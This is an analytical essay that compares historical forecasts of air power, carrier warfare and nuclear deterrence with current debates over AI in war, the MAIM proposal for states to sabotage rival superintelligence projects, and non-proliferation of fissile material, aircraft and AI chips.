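Bombing was also less accurate than expected. The Air Ministry thought that 27 bombers flying at 20,000 feet could drop forty tons into a square a quarter of a mile wide, but Titmuss thought a large tonnage had probably fallen into the sea, rivers or remote countryside. Radar and fighters caused heavy bomber losses in daylight raids, and in September 1940 the Germans switched to night bombing, when each ton caused fewer casualties because people were in shelters rather than on the streets.

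The error about morale was the most serious for Douhet's theory. Officials discussed using 17,000 regular troops to control the flight from London and prevent panic at stations. A committee of psychiatrists expected mental casualties to outnumber physical ones by three to one, which on the government's figures meant three or four million cases in six months. Titmuss read thousands of official papers and found hardly any basis for these fears except instinct. The planners had noticed that as many as 300,000 Londoners sheltered in the underground on a single night in 1918, and took this for panic, though it could equally have been prudence. The bombing of 1940 and 1941 did not break the country's will. Its main social effect, which few had planned for, was to drive 35 people from their homes for every civilian killed.

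In the forecasters' defence, the heavy attack came a year later than they expected, and Titmuss allows that morale might have looked less secure if the attack had come at once and at full strength. The forecast also prompted some of the precautions that helped make it wrong.

Airminded notes that air power writers based such forecasts on the last war because it was their only evidence, even though they insisted that the next war would be nothing like it. The Air Staff, for example, extrapolated from 21 tons of bombs in 1917 and 1918 to predict the effects of 36,000 tons.

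### What the theorists got right

Command of the air proved very valuable. Meilinger (1997), in *The Paths of Heaven*, credits Douhet with seeing that the country controlling the air would also control the surface, though he thinks Douhet grossly overestimated the effect of bombing on civilians. Biddle notes that the Allies could land in Normandy in 1944 because the German air force could not seriously interfere, and that control of the air helped save American and South Korean troops from being driven into the sea at Pusan in 1950.

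These successes differ from the one Douhet predicted, because command of the air in Normandy and Korea helped armies that were already fighting and did not replace them. Biddle agrees with the political scientist Robert Pape that air superiority is a precondition for coercive bombing but does not coerce anyone by itself. Air power shows that a technology can transform war without deciding wars alone. The advantage is not permanent either. Biddle warned in 2019 that accurate and fairly cheap air defences meant the United States could no longer be certain of controlling the air, even against much weaker opponents.

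### Aircraft carriers and the value of experiment

The US Navy gained its advantage in aircraft carriers by learning to use equipment that rivals also had. Daniels describes how the Navy, which had seen Japan as its main Pacific competitor since 1905, tested ideas for using carriers against the Japanese. Officers tried them first in war games at the Naval War College, then with real ships in large exercises called Fleet Problems. By analysing the results carefully, the Navy came to see carriers as a striking force and not merely as protection for battleships. Admiral William Moffett, who led naval aviation, brought aviators into the regular officer corps so that they could rise to command carriers and fleets.

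Daniels contrasts this with Japan, whose naval leaders, he argues, remained attached to battleships and failed to develop officers with aviation experience. This contrast is too sharp, because Japan's navy used carriers to destroy much of the American battleship fleet at Pearl Harbor, which it would not have attempted without understanding their value. Daniels also notes that Japan produced seven carriers in 1942 and 1943 while the United States produced ninety, but those figures reflect American industry at least as much as American thinking. He acknowledges that luck played a part, since Pearl Harbor left the US Navy with little choice but to rely on carriers, and Japan's risky ship designs and tactics contributed to its defeat at Midway.

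Britain is a better test of how much organisation matters, because it had pioneered the carrier and had some of the most advanced aircraft technology. It still fell behind the United States and Japan in naval aviation before the Second World War. Scharre (2026) partly blames the decision to put the Royal Air Force, rather than the navy, in charge of it.

Daniels points out that the comparison between the carrier and AI has limits. The carrier replaced the battleship in one kind of warfare, within one service, whereas AI has many uses across all the services. No single experiment will therefore show its value, and an application that works in one setting may fail in another. An earlier article from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that AI had not yet changed how the American or Chinese armed forces were organised and had done little to change how they fought.

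### What AI has done in Ukraine and Iran

Recent wars provide evidence of AI in combat, but it is easy to credit AI with the effects of the drones and missiles that carry it. Scharre's *Foreign Affairs* essay *Losing the War of the Future* contains enough detail to begin separating AI's effects from those of the weapons.

| Setting | What the weapons did | What AI added |
|---|---|---|
| Front line in Ukraine | Drones cause most Russian casualties and make it hard for either side to mass troops | Guidance over the last few hundred metres if jamming cuts off the pilot |
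| Ukrainian long-range strikes | Drones fly up to 600 miles | Navigation without GPS, by matching camera images to stored satellite pictures |
| Black Sea | Drone boats and missiles sank 13 Russian ships in two years | No contribution that Scharre mentions |
| American campaign against Iran, 2026 | Over 13,000 strikes in 39 days | Help with sorting intelligence, ranking targets and planning strikes |
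| Iranian attacks in the same war | Over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones fired; American aircraft and radars hit | No contribution that Scharre mentions |

In Ukraine, most drones still have a human pilot or use simple automation, such as flying between set points. AI helps most clearly by defeating one countermeasure, jamming, at the end of a flight. This matters a great deal to a pilot who would otherwise lose the drone, but it is a gradual improvement to a weapon that was already effective. Ukraine makes four million drones a year, and that scale of production probably matters more than the improvement from AI.

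The war with Iran, from 28 February to 8 April 2026, was probably the first in which a military made significant use of large language models on the battlefield. The American military ran them inside Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence from many sources. Scharre reports that planners used AI to prioritize targets and assemble strike packages (groups of aircraft and weapons sent on a mission) while commanders were redirecting aircraft in flight. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) gives a similar account.

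Neither article measures how much difference the models made, which would require comparing the speed and accuracy of planning with and without them. The United States defeated Iraq's army in 1991 without language models, so the number of strikes on Iran is weak evidence of AI's value. The outcome in Iran illustrates Schelling's distinction, because faster targeting can destroy more in a day but does not make an enemy more willing to yield. When Scharre wrote, American aircraft dominated the skies, but Iran's government was still in power and still had a stranglehold on the Strait of Hormuz.

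Cheap weapons that did not require advanced AI had a more obvious effect on the military balance. The United States used roughly half its Patriot interceptors, which cost $4 million each, in a war where the drones it was shooting at cost $35,000 or less. Iranian missiles also destroyed an E-3 early warning aircraft, leaving the United States with 15.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, Horowitz says he thinks war is increasingly different. But he dislikes the word "revolutionary" and recalls that people said much the same about precision weapons in the 1990s.

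### How long a lead lasts

Scharre argues that AI will erode American military superiority because the technology spreads faster than any armed force can absorb it. Chinese models trail the leading American ones by only a few months. One reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one, copying much of its ability at a fraction of the cost. Elbaum (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that a rival does not need to break into the Pentagon's systems if it can copy the public models that underlie them. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best freely downloadable models were about three months behind the most advanced models.

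If rivals soon have similar models, the advantage goes to whichever armed force uses them best, as it did with aircraft carriers. Scharre cites Stephen Biddle's research on land wars between 1956 and 1992, in which the opponents' military technology was on average less than three years apart. The American record on adoption is mixed. The Pentagon has given three million people access to language models, and over a million have used them. But its Replicator programme, which aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems, produced only hundreds. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) questions whether the American armed forces can soon achieve the transformation their leaders promise.

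Scharre's evidence is stronger for drones than for AI. The losses he describes in the Gulf came from missiles and cheap aircraft, and they show that smaller states can now hurt a great power, but not that access to a language model helped them. His argument about AI rests on the short gap between models, which measures what each side could use, not what it has used in war. He also wants tighter controls on chips, because a country that has copied a model still needs computing power to run it on a large scale. The United States could therefore keep a lasting advantage in how much AI it can run, which fits poorly with his claim that it cannot gain a discernible technological edge.

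Sudan's civil war shows how quickly an advantage in new weapons can disappear when outside suppliers arm the other side. *Every War Is Now a Drone War* (Bateman and Feldstein, 2026) describes how drones from Egypt, Turkey and Iran reportedly helped the army retake the capital, Khartoum. The United Arab Emirates then supplied the rival Rapid Support Forces with Chinese drones, which helped them capture El Fasher in Darfur. When both sides have the technology, the war may become longer rather than cheaper. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) argues that in wars for survival between technological equals, each side escalates until only large numbers of people can decide the outcome.

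Cyber operations are the most likely exception to slow adoption, because a model can do much of the work itself without a vehicle built around it. Anthropic and OpenAI both delayed releasing recent models because they feared that criminals or hostile states would use them in attacks. Anthropic instead gave its model, Mythos, to several technology companies so that they could find and repair weaknesses first. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, estimated in April 2026 that the best cyber capabilities of the time would be freely available within 12 to 18 months. How much attackers gain therefore depends on how many defenders act before then, just as the bomber's effect depended on how the other side prepared.

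### The claim that superintelligence would be decisive

The evidence so far fits a gradual advantage, but it comes from systems far short of superintelligence. The MAIM proposal rests on the argument that there is a threshold, because a superintelligent system could disable a rival's defences and command before the rival caught up. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, has compared AI's effect on warfare to that of nuclear weapons.

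Like Douhet's theory, the claim that AI would give the leading state a decisive military advantage depends on several steps, all of which must succeed. AI must first speed up AI research so much that a small lead grows instead of shrinking. The leader must keep rivals from copying or stealing the result. The system must then find ways to defeat real forces, such as submarines at sea or missiles on mobile launchers, and the leader must be able to build and use whatever the plan requires. Finally, the first attack must succeed so completely that the rival cannot retaliate. If any step failed, the leader would have a large advantage but not a decisive one.

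Those who expect slow diffusion doubt most of these steps. Ding and Dafoe found that electricity took decades to change armed forces, and the carrier case suggests that people and organisations set much of the pace. According to Airminded, believers in the singularity are just as likely to be right as the prophets of the bomber were. *Today's AI Threat*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, objects to all-or-nothing comparisons with nuclear war and instead compares AI to nuclear winter, a spreading disruption whose course is uncertain.

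The superintelligence claim could still be true even though the bombing forecasts failed. Twenty-four years after Douhet's book, one aircraft could destroy a city, which was much closer to what he had imagined. He was wrong to attribute that power to the bombers and explosives of his own time. Similarly, someone could be wrong about today's language models but right about a later system.

Scharre's argument about diffusion also applies less well to this case. Distillation requires access to a model's outputs, so rivals would find it harder to copy a company's best system if the company kept it to itself. The few months that separate public models may therefore be a poor estimate of the gap between a secret system and its rivals.

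The threshold view would be favoured if two things were observed together. The leader's advantage would keep growing although its rivals were spending heavily to catch up, and a new system would repeatedly defeat forces of similar size and training that knew it was coming and were free to adapt. If the lead stays at a few months, and results depend mainly on which side has trained longer, has better data and has reorganised itself, the gradual view is more likely to be right. A demonstration against an undefended computer network would be weak evidence, for the same reason that raids on an unprepared London in 1917 were a poor guide to the effects of bombing in 1940. A government with a decisive system would also have strong reasons to hide it, so its rivals might see the evidence only when it was too late to negotiate.

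### What uncertainty does to negotiations

Governments have to decide whether to limit a technology before they know how much military advantage it will give. This uncertainty can hinder an agreement, but it can also help when no government has much to lose by agreeing. In 1899 the powers meeting at The Hague agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons, when the military value of doing so was unknown. By 1907, when the agreement came up for renewal, airships and aeroplanes were flying, and France, Germany and Russia did not sign.

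States may also limit the wrong thing. The Washington naval conference of 1921 and 1922 put strict limits on battleships, which most admirals considered the decisive weapon. The limits left room for carriers, and Meilinger recounts that the United States had three in service by the end of the decade. The treaty therefore restrained battleships when their importance was about to decline and encouraged the carriers that replaced them. A treaty confined to autonomous weapons would carry the same risk.

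Rivals developing superintelligence might accept a limit on both sides while they don't know who would win a race. Once a government knows it is ahead, it has less reason to agree. But while the outcome is uncertain, each is also tempted to continue in case the winner does gain a military advantage, and exaggerating that advantage increases the temptation. British ministers who believed that bombing would kill 600,000 people wanted both protection from bombers and bombers of their own.

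When the advantage is gradual, governments lose less by waiting, so they tend to keep their options open. They also need to experiment to find out what a system can do, and the officers and companies whose budgets depend on those experiments have an interest in continuing them. Negotiators could respond with limits that expire after a few years unless the parties renew them. A government unsure of a weapon's value can sign such an agreement more easily, but it can also leave when the weapon begins to look useful, as happened in 1907.

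## Deterrence by bombers, by nuclear retaliation and by threats against AI projects

A government that refuses to give up a weapon, or doubts that its rivals will, can try to deter those rivals instead. Britain tried to deter Germany with bombers in the 1930s, and the United States and the Soviet Union later deterred each other with nuclear weapons. MAIM would use the threat of sabotage to stop a rival's AI project before it succeeded.

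### How nuclear deterrence works

Nuclear deterrence works only if a government considering a nuclear attack believes that the victim has weapons able to reach it, that enough of them would survive the attack, and that the victim would fire them.

It is fairly easy to establish that a country has tested a nuclear weapon. After the Soviet Union secretly tested its first bomb in 1949, British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters. According to the Modern War Institute article, some senior officials in Washington still did not want to believe the news and needed further evidence.

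An attacker would find it hard to escape nuclear retaliation. Suppose a state has 300 warheads and a surprise attack would destroy 90 per cent of them. If missile defences stopped half of the remaining thirty, fifteen would still arrive and could destroy fifteen cities. To leave only three surviving warheads, the attacker would have to destroy 99 per cent of the arsenal and be confident beforehand of doing so.

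How well a state hides its warheads can matter more than how many it has. If a state with 300 warheads moves 60 of them to submarines that an attacker cannot find, an attack that destroys 90 per cent of the other 240 leaves it with 84. If it instead buys another 300 that are as vulnerable as the first 300, an attack that destroys 90 per cent of them all leaves it with 60.

The victim must also seem willing to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the trigger for nuclear retaliation is unmistakable. The established nuclear powers tolerate one another's arsenals, and a launch is visible and easy to attribute. Lonergan, following Thomas Schelling, adds that a deterrent threat must contain a reassurance, because a rival that expects punishment whatever it does has no reason to hold back. The threat of nuclear retaliation contains this reassurance,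 since a state that does not attack does not trigger it.

The United States and the Soviet Union both kept looking for ways out of this position. According to Fujimoto and Benz, the two countries put several warheads on each missile and worked on better defences, and the resulting instability led them to arms control. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, they agreed to limit their missile defences, which made it more certain that a small surviving force would get through.

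The temptation to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces remains. Glaser and Fetter (2016) examine an American strategy of damage limitation, under which the United States would attack China's nuclear forces and command systems, then try to intercept whatever China still managed to launch. But RAND, an American research organisation, judges in a report that China now has a secure second-strike capability.

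### Britain's attempt to deter with bombers

Stanley Baldwin, a leading member of Britain's coalition government, told the House of Commons in November 1932 that "the bomber will always get through". He concluded that the only defence was to kill the enemy's women and children faster than the enemy killed Britain's. He was speaking in a debate on disarmament and meant this partly as a warning. But after Germany left the Geneva disarmament conference the following year, his reasoning became a case for building bombers.

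In March 1934 Baldwin promised that Britain would not be weaker in the air than any country within striking distance, a policy that became known as air parity. The government's first expansion scheme, that July, bought front-line aircraft but few reserves, because its main purpose was to impress Germany. In March 1935 Hitler told British ministers that Germany had already reached parity. He was exaggerating, but two months later Baldwin admitted to Parliament that he had been wrong about how fast German air strength would grow.

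Parity in front-line aircraft was a poor measure of what Britain could do to Germany, because it did not reflect range, bomb load, reserves or crew skill. Many of the light bombers in the British count could not reach important German targets from British airfields. In 1937 the head of Bomber Command reported that his force was not ready for war.

The threat of bombing was also poorly suited to stopping Hitler's expansion. He sent troops into the Rhineland, annexed Austria and dismembered Czechoslovakia without attacking Britain, so to bomb Germany in response, Britain would have had to start an exchange that its ministers expected to lose. Their fear of bombing was one reason they gave way at Munich in September 1938, and in effect bombers deterred the British government more than the German one. That same month, the German air force general Hellmuth Felmy, whose command would have had to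 carry out an attack on Britain, reported that he lacked the means for a decisive one.

Meanwhile Baldwin's claim was becoming less true. Britain began developing radar in 1935, and fast new fighters followed. In December 1937 Thomas Inskip, the minister who coordinated defence, persuaded the Cabinet to give fighters priority over bombers. He argued that the air force's task was to stop Germany from knocking Britain out of the war, not to deliver a knock-out blow of its own. Britain was moving from deterrence by punishment, which threatens to retaliate against an attacker, to deterrence by denial, which makes the attack likely to fail.

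When Germany invaded Poland in September 1939, Britain honoured its guarantee and declared war, but its bombers mostly dropped leaflets and attacked warships. Neither government bombed the other's cities until 1940. Fear of reprisals may have contributed to this early restraint, but it did not prevent the war.

A conventional threat was much weaker than the thirty surviving warheads in the nuclear example. Thirty bombers of the period could carry about forty tons of bombs. German bombing of Britain killed slightly less than one person per ton over the whole war, so forty tons would on average have killed fewer than forty people. An air force therefore needed most of its bombers to survive and keep flying for months, which made it tempting to strike the enemy's airfields first. This comparison is an inference from the history of bombing, but it suggests that having as many weapons as a rival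 does not deter by itself, and that the losses a state can still inflict after being attacked matter more.

### The MAIM proposal

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, assumes that a superintelligence could give one state decisive power, even over a nuclear-armed rival. Other states would therefore disable the project before it succeeded rather than wait to see how the superintelligence was used. A government that expected this would have less reason to start such a project.

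The threatened attacks escalate in steps, from covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run, to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Escalating gradually gives the other side chances to stop.

Hendrycks and his co-authors think states will fall into this behaviour whether or not anyone recommends it, but that the result will be stable only if governments work at it. In their view, governments should tell each other which projects they would attack, keep the means to do so, build large data centres away from cities and avoid fortifying them. Governments also need enough transparency to tell a data centre that runs consumer services from one used in a bid for dominance. The paper draws parallels with the ABM Treaty, which left both superpowers open to attack, and with the Open Skies Treaty of 1992, which let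 states fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory.

Although MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, it threatens preventive action, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an essay written in the MAIM authors' voice, blurs this distinction by describing both preemptive sabotage and "retaliation" against a rival's project. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) state more clearly in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM means preemption. They compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme and object to critics who judge it by the standards of nuclear retaliation.

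A threat to prevent is much harder to manage than a threat to retaliate, because the state making it has to act on a forecast of what a rival's project will become, rather than respond to an attack that has happened. It may attack a rival that was never going to use its AI aggressively. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first.

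The record of attacks on nuclear programmes is a closer precedent for MAIM than mutual assured destruction is, but it is not encouraging. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States have attacked Iran's nuclear sites. None of these countries had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. American officials considered attacking China's programme before its first test in 1964 and decided against it. MAIM would require states that already have nuclear arsenals to make believable threats to sabotage each other's AI projects.

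### When sabotage would pay

A short calculation shows what such a threat depends on. Let p be the chance that the rival's project would bring it dominance, L the loss to the other state if it did, q the chance that sabotage would stop the project, and C the expected cost of the rival's retaliation. A state gains from sabotage when

q × p × L > C

In an invented example, L is 100 and C is 20. If sabotage has an even chance of working (q = 0.5), it is worthwhile when p is above 0.4. If it has a one in five chance (q = 0.2), it is never worthwhile, because even if the project is certain to bring dominance (p = 1), the expected benefit is 20, which only equals C.

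A threat can be worth carrying out and still fail to deter, even when both governments calculate correctly. If p and q are both 0.5, sabotage brings an expected benefit of 25 against a cost of 20, so the threatening state would attack. If dominance is worth 100 to the rival, its 25 per cent chance of success after allowing for sabotage is worth 25. It therefore goes ahead with a project that costs 10, and the threatening state attacks.

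*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), argues that a state that halts its own AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it may as well continue. Threatening only the project therefore adds little punishment for trying to complete it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research, it might choose less dangerous methods, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They also doubt that any state would race regardless of the consequences if it expected such a response. This is a reasonable case that MAIM would slow a rival down, but that is a smaller claim than that MAIM would deter one. They also count fortification as a useful burden on the rival, although the original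 proposal treats it as a source of danger.

### What a rival could see

The value of p has to come from intelligence, which many critics think would be too poor. According to the Modern War Institute article, the first superintelligence is unlikely to leave anything like the radioactive particles that revealed the Soviet nuclear test in 1949. Lonergan adds that MAIM assumes that there is a clear line between having the capability and lacking it, and that a state that develops it will succeed in using it militarily.

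Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at what they call an intelligence recursion, in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation of AI with no human involvement. They think this could turn a lead of a few months into an insurmountable one. They also think that, under most projections, the recursion would take months or years to produce a superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. David Abecassis, one of the critics they answer, thinks it might take only days or weeks.

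The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop work on superintelligence altogether, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this line comes too late and is too unclear. It expects AI's contribution to AI research to grow smoothly, so a state could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. A model built to write better software will probably also be better at AI research, whatever its makers intended. Foreign intelligence services would have to judge this progress from outside, when even developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will do. Developers can also improve a model considerably after training.

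The physical evidence may also mislead. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, accepts that states should watch chips, computing power and data centres but warns that new algorithms and designs may matter as much. For example, DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 needed much less infrastructure than leading American models and surprised senior American officials. Arnold also imagines a false alarm, in which China stockpiles chips for a national cloud service and the United States mistakes this for a race to superintelligence.

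In the invented example, with q at 0.5, a government that mistakenly puts p at 0.5 when it is really 0.1 will attack, accepting a loss of 20 to avoid an expected loss of 5. Waiting for better information is also dangerous, because the project might succeed in the meantime. If each side knows that the other is making this calculation, each also has a reason to strike first. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

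Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence does not need a precise threshold. American generals have hinted at nuclear retaliation for a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. But everyone would notice if the grid failed, even if they were unsure how the United States would respond. Under MAIM, governments might disagree about whether anything had happened.

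Inspections could help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* says that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them. MIRI finds this circular, because a state needs to monitor the red line before it can make a convincing threat, and needs the threat to obtain inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states can start with ordinary espionage and move to agreed verification later. That is plausible while security at AI companies stays as lax as they say it is, but the threat of sabotage would give governments good reason to tighten it.

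### What sabotage could destroy

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja have far fewer targets in mind. Frontier development needs hardware worth billions of dollars, housed in data centres that are too large and hot to bury easily. A hostile power could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

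Their description fits AI development that depends on a few enormous sites. It would fit less well if developers learned to spread training across many smaller ones, which Wildeford and Delaney consider possible. A state could also rebuild a damaged data centre or move the work elsewhere.

Sabotage may only delay a project. MIRI points out that developers watch training closely and can return to a saved copy if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the small sample of war games that MIRI's author has seen, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed AI development but never halted it. A state that only delays a rival's project may have to attack again and risk retaliation each time.

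AI could make cyberattacks more effective. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, finds that publicly known cyber operations have mostly fallen short of strategic effects, mainly because expert staff have been scarce. He expects AI to ease that shortage, which would raise q, although defenders could use the same tools. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects instead became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, MAIM would depend entirely on threats of ballistic attack and become dangerously unstable.

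A reader defending MAIM in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article suggested that stealing a rival's model counts as a form of maiming, since it narrows the gap between the two states. Theft destroys nothing and would probably provoke a weaker response than a missile strike, but it leaves two states with a dangerous system instead of one.

### Attribution and retaliation

Wildeford and Delaney object that AI could disguise who carried out an attack, for example by imitating another country's coding style. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because a government that expects sabotage will be deterred whoever carries it out.

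They are right that sabotage ruins a training run whoever carries it out. But they also say that early attacks would serve as messages when other communication had failed, and an anonymous attack is a poor message because the target might take it for an accident or blame the wrong country. Secrecy also lowers C for the attacker, so states might resort to sabotage more often while learning less from each other's behaviour.

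If the target identifies the attacker, C could be very high. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Such a threat might protect American data centres as well as the power grid. The deterrence that Hendrycks and Khoja cite as successful could therefore stop China from carrying out its part of MAIM. In the invented calculation, raising C from 20 to 60 makes sabotage not worthwhile, even when it has a 50% chance of working and the rival's project is certain to succeed.

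Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials grasp the stakes. The RAND commentary criticises sabotage as unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance is the real aggression and that disabling it would be self-defence. They also say that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would bring. This is a fair point about poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs, but it is less convincing about a declared policy of sabotage, which gives the other side something new to fear.

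### If the winner takes everything

An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that a winner-takes-all AI race removes mutual deterrence. Nuclear deterrence produces a stalemate because neither side can win. If the first state to build a human-level or better AI gains permanent supremacy, each side has a reason to launch an unfinished and unsafe system before the other does. Because only the winner benefits but everyone shares the risk of catastrophe, both governments may keep going even if they think the technology could destroy them.

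The argument depends on how large and lasting the winner's advantage would be, and on whether the winner could keep control of its system. "Superintelligence Strategy", which proposes MAIM, accepts much of the argument and relies on sabotage to prevent anyone from gaining that advantage. But a very large advantage also makes sabotage harder to restrain. If L is 1,000 instead of 100 and C is still 20, sabotage with only a one in five chance of working is worthwhile whenever p is above 0.1, so governments that believed the stakes were this high would attack on weak evidence.

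Mazarr rejects the premise of a single decisive moment. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, and to take years to produce usable weapons or goods. Most reports he has seen suggest that Chinese experts also view the competition as gradual. If he is right, no single project would justify a war, so there would be much less need for MAIM.

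Surviving nuclear weapons would also limit the winner's power. Delaney's IAPS analysis, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, considers how a superintelligence might disarm a nuclear state. He thinks the defender could isolate its command systems from outside networks, and that even swarms of tiny drones sent to block missile launchers would probably leave dozens of warheads usable. The defender would then be in the position of the state with thirty surviving warheads. Delaney nevertheless puts the probability that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it at about 70 per cent. A government might act on that fear even if its warheads would have protected it.

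### Arms control if MAIM held

If states did deter one another in this way, arms control could make mistakes less likely and limit the threatened sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes transparency, remote data centres and restraint in fortifying them. The other measures in the table, and some of their Cold War counterparts, are inferences from the arguments above.

| Measure | Cold War counterpart | What it would do under MAIM | Main difficulty |
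|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed list of forbidden research, with notice of large training runs | Advance notice of missile launches | Narrow disagreements about which projects are dangerous | The list ages as methods change |
| Observation and inspection of large data centres | Open Skies flights | Reduce false alarms | Inspectors could learn commercial or military secrets |
| Limits on fortifying or dispersing AI projects | ABM Treaty | Keep each side's projects open to sabotage | Protection against thieves and terrorists suffers too |
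| Large data centres away from cities | Missile silos in remote areas | Reduce civilian deaths from a physical attack | Many data centres already stand near cities |
| Ban on sabotaging nuclear command systems | Ban on interfering with the satellites that verified treaties | Keep an attack on AI from looking like the start of a nuclear war | Spying on a network can look like preparation for an attack |

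MIRI would draw the line earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating the computing power that frontier training needs. Outsiders could observe these activities more easily than automated research and would have more time to respond. But governments would also delay useful civilian AI, which MAIM is meant to avoid.

The two camps disagree most sharply about limits on fortification. Mazarr wants states to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to disperse, conceal and defend their own so that such an attack would fail. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also draw on the Cold War to argue for a more resilient AI industry. They treat a protected data centre rather like a missile submarine, which discourages attack because it can survive one. Under MAIM, a protected data centre is more like a missile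 defence, which alarms a rival because it removes the rival's means of response.

A protected data centre that runs hospitals, factories and ordinary military planning is unthreatening in the same way as a submarine, which can deter without being used to conquer anyone, but a protected project that might let its owner disarm everyone else is a threat. The same building could house both, so a treaty on fortification would need inspectors to establish what the computers were doing.

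The leading state would also have to accept the treaty. Both superpowers accepted the ABM Treaty partly because each had a secure second strike and neither expected to escape the other's retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney assume that the United States is ahead in AI and note that it may not want to give up a chance of dominance. Under MAIM, it would have to leave its most valuable AI projects exposed to Chinese sabotage and persuade or compel the companies that own them to accept this.

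## Who can obtain fissile material, aircraft and AI chips

Deterrence applies to governments that have a technology or are close to having it. *Superintelligence Strategy* also proposes non-proliferation, to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and rogue regimes, whose decisions are harder to influence. Non-proliferation works best when a weapon depends on an input that only a few suppliers can make and that those suppliers can track.

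### Fissile material and the treaty bargain

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, meaning uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Uranium ore is fairly common, but less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-235, and a bomb normally needs a concentration of about 90 per cent. States usually enrich uranium, or raise this concentration, by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges. They can also run uranium through a reactor and then chemically extract plutonium from the radioactive spent fuel, which is called reprocessing. The IAEA assumes that a first bomb takes about 25 kilograms of uranium-235 or 8 kilograms of plutonium. A state with that much material still has to build the weapon, but it can use smaller buildings that are easier to hide.

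The scarce input for nuclear weapons is therefore a manufactured product. Horowitz and Kahn argue that nuclear technology, unlike AI, depends on finite raw materials found in few places, but this is truer of enriched uranium than of uranium ore. Advanced chips are similar, because silicon is one of the most common elements but few companies can make the chips.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, made control of fissile material part of a bargain. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, all of which had tested a weapon before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. These five promise not to help anyone else obtain nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members give up nuclear weapons and let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material. In return they may use nuclear energy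 for peaceful purposes and can expect help with it.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them now: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China; India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty; and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining in 1991. The scarcity of fissile material explains only part of this record. Germany and Japan have long had the industry to build a bomb, but they also had American protection. Boudreaux and colleagues, as cited by Hatz, argue that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from keeping the number of nuclear states small.

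The controls also failed in some cases. India's 1974 test used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their rules. In the mid-1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan. Even with the designs, Pakistan needed about a decade to produce enough enriched uranium for a weapon, because it had to build the centrifuges and learn to run them.

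### How aircraft spread

Aviation did not depend on a material as hard to obtain as enriched uranium. Companies sold aircraft, engines and the right to build them, often for civil use. In the 1930s Douglas licensed its DC-3 airliner to buyers in the Soviet Union and Japan, and both countries built it as a military transport. In 1947 Rolls-Royce delivered Nene jet engines to the Soviet Union with the British government's approval. Soviet engineers copied the engine for the MiG-15, which was fighting American aircraft over Korea in 1950.

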